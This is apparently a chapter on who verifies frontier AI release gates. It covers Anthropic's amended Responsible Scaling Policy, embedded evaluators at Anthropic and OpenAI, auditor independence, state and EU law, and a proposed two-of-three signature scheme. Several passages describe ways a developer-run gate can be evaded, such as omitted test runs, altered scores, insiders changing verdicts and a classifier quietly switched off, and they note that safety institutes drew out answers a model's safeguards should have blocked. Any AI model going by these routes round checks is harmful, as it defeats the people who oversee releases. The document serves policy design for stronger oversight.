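Anthropic has documented the changes to its gate in unusual detail. It first issued its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules on catastrophic risk, in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the first version defined capability levels and the safeguards each required, and Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

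Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026 and dropped that pledge. Anthropic now commits to delay in two situations, both involving models that could compress two years of AI progress into one. In the first, it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. In the second, it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, and its own safeguards are weaker than theirs. Anthropic decides whether either situation applies, and the policy acknowledges that the company will often lack the information to tell. Version 3.1 clarified that Anthropic remains free to pause in other circumstances, but doesn't require it to.

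Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change. The thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests weren't enough to show that the risk was high. Longer studies didn't settle the question, partly because more powerful models were available by the time the studies finished. Governments had also acted more slowly than Anthropic had hoped, and one company might be unable to achieve some of the later safeguards alone. The policy adds that if one developer pauses while others continue, those with the weakest protections set the pace. Anthropic considered defining the higher levels to be easy to meet, but rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy.

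These are serious reasons, and Anthropic published them with the new text. The episode still shows how little a verifier can rely on a rule that the developer can amend. The pledge to pause mattered most when keeping it would be expensive, and Anthropic withdrew it before reaching the levels where it expected to face that expense. A regulator who had used the 2023 text to predict how the company would treat a model in 2027 would have been wrong, although nobody had broken a rule.

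Under version 3.0, the main decisions belong to these people:

| Decision | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| Where the thresholds lie | Anthropic, in the policy |
| How to assess the risk | Its internal experts |
| Whether the assessment is adequate and the model may go ahead | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
| What the policy means in a doubtful case | The Responsible Scaling Officer |
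| Amendments | The same two people propose them; the Board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust |

The trust is a group of people who own no shares in Anthropic and choose some of its directors. The Board and the trust normally learn of a decision after the chief executive and the officer have made it. They have to approve it only if it relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models create much of the risk anyway. Employees are a further check because most can read the unredacted risk reports and report violations anonymously.

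Anthropic amends the policy often. Its changelog lists four more versions in the 134 days between version 3.0 and 8 July 2026. One of them revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, which is the closest thing in the policy to the limit in condition (a). Some changes tighten the policy, such as the one in April 2026 that gave the trust the power to request outside reviews and approve the choice of reviewers. Others narrow it. In May 2025, the month it first activated its "ASL-3" safeguards, the company excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that the matching security standard had to withstand. That may be a realistic standard for preventing theft, but insiders are the people best placed to alter a verdict in a developer-run gate.

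Anthropic also reviewed its own compliance in 2024 and reported several lapses. One round of tests was three days late, and some tests didn't use basic techniques for drawing out a model's ability, such as letting it reason step by step. Anthropic judged the risk minimal, and the next version of its policy extended the interval between tests from three months to six. A company that publishes its lapses is more believable than one that reports none, but outsiders couldn't tell whether there were others.

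Version 3.0 provides for two kinds of outside review. About once a year, a third party checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures. This review covers only "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Outside experts also comment on a risk report, but this is required only if the report covers a highly capable model and leaves out important information. They receive the report after the chief executive has approved it and have 30 days to comment, so the model may already be in service when they object. The policy doesn't require either group to verify the software or machines that produced the test results.

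### Four ways to run the example gate

A developer can run the whole gate itself, let outside evaluators watch from inside the company, hire a contractor to run the checks, or submit to a public body.

| Who runs it | What leaves the developer's control | What the verifier must newly trust | Access the outsiders need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Nothing | Nobody new | None |
| Developer, with embedded evaluators | Part of the published account of the result | The evaluators, and the agreement that limits what they see and publish | Models, logs, code and staff; build system and machines if they are to check the evidence itself |
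| Contractor | Test questions, harness, grader, scoring and a signature | The contractor's staff, its security, and whoever chooses and pays it | Weights, or a TEE that holds them; for condition (b), also logs, build system and serving machines |
| Public body | The same, plus the threshold, exceptions and amendments | Officials, their technical skill and the government behind them | The same, with a legal right to enter and inspect |

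In all four arrangements, the developer still owns the machines that serve customers. A contractor can remove almost all of the developer's control over condition (a) by running the test elsewhere. It can't do that for condition (b), because the classifier has to screen traffic on the developer's machines. To check that condition, outsiders have to inspect the developer's systems, no matter who employs the outsiders.

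### Evaluators inside the company

Anthropic and OpenAI both promised in September 2026 to give outside evaluators access like an employee's. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) supports such access, arguing that a test of the finished model could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. It also argues that many risks depend on the controls around a model, such as whether the company's monitors cover every deployment. For a compliance gate, full coverage is the completeness claim, which someone inside the company can examine better than someone querying the model from outside.

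On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun to receive access to its internal systems. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to those systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require redactions in narrow categories. METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified.

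The METR team cannot see customer data or the model's architecture. For the example gate, this means it could not read a sample of allowed conversations to find out how many dangerous requests the classifier misses in service. Nor could it independently recompute a response, which requires knowing how the model is built. Both checks would need some further arrangement, such as a sealed environment. The team also reads Anthropic's logs on Anthropic's computers, so it might never learn of a test run that the logging system omitted. Unlike a cryptographic method, however, its members could ask colleagues about omitted runs.

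Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic compared its arrangement with METR to regulators' practice of stationing examiners inside large banks. The daily work may be similar, but METR can only publish what it finds, while a bank examiner acts under a statute for an agency that can order the bank to stop an activity.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with four evaluators: METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Apollo has a team of six for four months. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what employees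 say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

That last rule lets OpenAI decide which statements readers can see, though there is a reasonable argument for it, because an employee's casual remark may be mistaken. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. Staff messages are a likely place to find a bypass. If an engineer switched off the classifier for one customer during an outage, the change might be missing from the official log but would probably appear in a message to a colleague. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist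 for such assessments, that evaluators can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

OpenAI's list of what evaluators may receive includes source code, model checkpoints, training and test data, and monitoring systems, but not the build system or the physical machines. An evaluator could therefore read the code that sends every request through the classifier, but might have no way to confirm that the servers run that code.

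### Contractors and the people who pay them

Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was Accenture, a commercial contractor whose specialist AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for the work directly, and that the two companies already run a joint business group under a partnership from December 2025. An open letter from a group of evaluators argues that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the developers they assess. A contractor with such business could lose much more than its audit fee if it reported that a developer had failed.

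An experiment on pollution audits gives good evidence of how much this matters. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan studied factories in Gujarat, India, that had to hire auditors to measure their pollution. Normally, each factory chose and paid its own auditor, and the auditors reported many readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were above it. The researchers randomly assigned auditors to a random half of the factories, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had others repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report a false pass, and their factories reduced their pollution.

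A pollution reading is easier to repeat than a judgement about whether a model is dangerous, so the effect may be smaller for AI. The remedy still carries over well. A regulator could assign the contractor, collect the fee from the developer, pay it to the contractor whatever the verdict, and have someone else retest a sample of models. The attested test designed by Schnabl and colleagues helps with the retesting, because they expect users to keep their attested responses and use them to prove an audit's shortcomings to the regulator.

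Measures to protect trade secrets can make an auditor less independent. According to *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report in The Indian Express, evaluators and developers have discussed barring a team embedded at one company from working at another at the same time, to keep secrets from reaching rivals. But an evaluator with only one client would depend on that client for its income, which Anthropic warns against in its own criteria for reviewers.

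The Reuters report also says that on 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over publication, and that by 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have changed. Anthropic says this doesn't describe all its discussions, and OpenAI says it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports. Anthropic's terms still differ between evaluators. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation reviewing the chemical and biological chapter of a risk report, is in the lowest of three tiers and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Readers who see that outsiders found no problem therefore need to know which tier those outsiders were in.

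### What the law makes outsiders check

Illinois has gone furthest among the American states. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, became law on 6 July 2026. Starting on 1 January 2028, large developers must hire an independent third party to audit their compliance (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act do not require this (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*). Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the audit requirement as a move from self-reporting to independent verification.

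How much the audit verifies depends on what the auditor has to examine. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* summarises the act as requiring each developer to write, publish and annually update its own safety framework, and as setting rules for the audit's access, reporting, retention and publication. The summary mentions no duty to test the software or machines behind the developer's evidence. An auditor who finds that the records match the framework could report compliance even if someone had altered the scores before they were recorded. If the developer loosened its framework last month, the audit may only confirm that the developer follows the looser version.

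Two California bills introduced in 2025 address who audits AI systems. SB 813 proposed that the state designate private organisations to certify AI systems, with some legal protection for certified developers. AB 1405 proposed a state register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. A register would help a regulator exclude bad auditors, but it wouldn't give auditors access to the build system.

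The European Commission has stronger powers, which it has been able to enforce with fines since August 2026. Article 92 of the EU AI Act lets it evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can demand access to the model through an API or other technical means, including source code. But it may do this only if the developer's documents are insufficient or it is investigating a systemic risk, and no one has to make such a check before a model is released. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found in April 2026 that the EU, the United States and Britain all relied on developers' self-reported compute figures and had no independent technical way to verify them.

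The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary. Anthropic describes it as a pledge to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. OpenAI, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, says the signatories agreed to "independent assessments of our safety controls". Neither description includes a commitment to let outsiders verify a company's machines or to hold back a model they reject.

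Government testing has mostly been voluntary too. In 2024, the American and British AI safety institutes jointly tested an updated version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet under agreements with the company. FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation* reports that the institutes got the model to give answers its safeguards should have prevented. Under such an agreement, the developer decides what to do about the finding.

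Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since gone further by calling for compulsory testing by qualified third parties and a government agency that can block or withdraw dangerous models, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. The model is the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft. The developer would no longer set the threshold, grant exceptions or give final approval, but the agency wouldn't necessarily have the expertise to do this well. The FAA lets some employees of aircraft makers do certification work on its behalf, and congressional investigators criticised this arrangement after two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019. An AI agency without enough engineers may similarly leave the checks to the developer and approve the results in its own name. It may also come under political pressure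 to approve a national champion's models.

### The developers' case for keeping control

Developers have good reasons not to give outsiders full access. Giving a contractor a copy of the weights creates another place they could be stolen from. Some of what evaluators see would help attackers or competitors. Outside tests also take time, and Anthropic's experience with biology studies suggests that the results of a slow test may apply to a model that is already out of date. Condition (a) requires getting the model to perform well, and the developer's staff usually know best how to do that.

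The security argument is much stronger against handing over the weights than against letting someone else decide whether the model passes, because a signer can rely on a TEE, a sealed environment or a proof instead of a copy of the weights. The argument from expertise is a reason for the developer's engineers to help prepare the test, but not for them to choose the threshold. Since the developer wants a low score, somebody independent should also check that the engineers tried hard to get a high one. The argument about speed justifies giving the outsiders a deadline. If they miss it, another approved signer can take over, so a delay neither blocks every release nor leads to automatic approval.

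### Two signatures out of three

Separation of duties means that no one person or organisation can complete a sensitive operation alone. In an accounts department, the person who approves a supplier doesn't also send the payment. Developers already apply this internally. In 2024, Anthropic planned to require another employee's approval, a written justification and a hardware security key before anyone got temporary access to model weights. That restrains a rogue engineer but not the company that employs both the engineer and the approver, so a release gate needs signatures from different organisations.

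Suppose the loader accepts a model only with signatures from two of these three: a contractor, a nonprofit evaluator and a public body. The contractor runs the test for condition (a) and produces this record:

```
bundle:       hash of weights, prompts, classifier and settings
test:         version 4, with hashes of questions, harness and grader
result:       2.7%, interval 0 to 4.9%
rule:         upper end must be below 5%, policy version 3
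runs:         1
exceptions:   none
valid until:  90 days after the second signature
```

The contractor signs a hash of the record. The nonprofit checks the log, finds a second run that the record doesn't mention, and refuses to sign. The public body investigates and finds that a power cut stopped the second run after four questions. It has the contractor correct the record to show two runs. The contractor signs the new version, and the public body adds its signature. The loader then verifies that both signatures cover the same record, that they come from different organisations, and that the bundle in memory has the right hash. The nonprofit's refusal and its reasons stay in a log outside the company, so anyone can later judge whether the other two were right.

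The loader has to count organisations rather than keys. Otherwise, Accenture and Faculty could supply two signatures between them.

If the developer is one of the three signers, it needs to persuade only one of the other two, because it wants the pass and will always sign. Suppose, as with the three chip vendors, that each outsider independently has a 10 per cent chance of signing for a bad model and the same chance of failing to sign for a good one.

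| Rule | Bad model passes | Good model blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One named outsider must sign | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Two of three, including the developer | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| Two of three, all outsiders | 0.028 | 0.028 |
| Both of two outsiders | 0.01 | 0.19 |

If the developer is one of the three signers, the rule is nearly twice as likely to pass a bad model as a rule that requires a single outside signature.

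The failures are independent only if the signers examine different evidence. If all three read the score from the same file supplied by the developer, one false entry misleads them all. The two-of-three rule also works only if every signer checks everything that matters. If the contractor checks only the score, the nonprofit only the log and the public body only the threshold, a model can get two signatures without passing the third check. If the signers divide the work this way, all three have to sign.

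### Exceptions and amendments

Any workable gate needs exceptions. Suppose that on a Saturday someone finds a way past the classifier in condition (b), and the developer has a fix within an hour. The fix needs a new approval, and waiting until Monday for two signatures would leave customers with either a dangerous service or no service.

One solution is a temporary exception that needs only one outside signature, from an organisation that keeps someone on call. The exception records who asked for it, why, and exactly which files it covers. The loader accepts it only after it appears in a transparency log and stops accepting it after 72 hours. Renewing it takes the usual two signatures, because otherwise a developer could run the service on one exception after another. If a developer uses two exceptions a week rather than two a year, this suggests that it is using them as an easier way to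 release models and not just for emergencies.

Stopping a model should be easier than approving one, so any one of the three signers could suspend an approval. The developer might lose a lot of business from a mistaken suspension, and a signer under a rival government might deliberately order an unjustified one, so the other two signers should be able to lift a suspension within a day if they agree.

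Changes to the loader's list of approved signers, or to the number of signatures it requires, should need the same outside signatures as a release. Otherwise, the developer could overrule everyone on the list. Changes to the written rule should need those signatures too. Anthropic's policy allows the company to publish an amendment on the day it takes effect. If an amendment instead needed two outside signatures and 30 days' notice, and applied only to models submitted afterwards, a developer could still argue that a threshold had become unrealistic. But it would have to persuade the outside signers first, and it couldn't change the limit for a model that had just failed.
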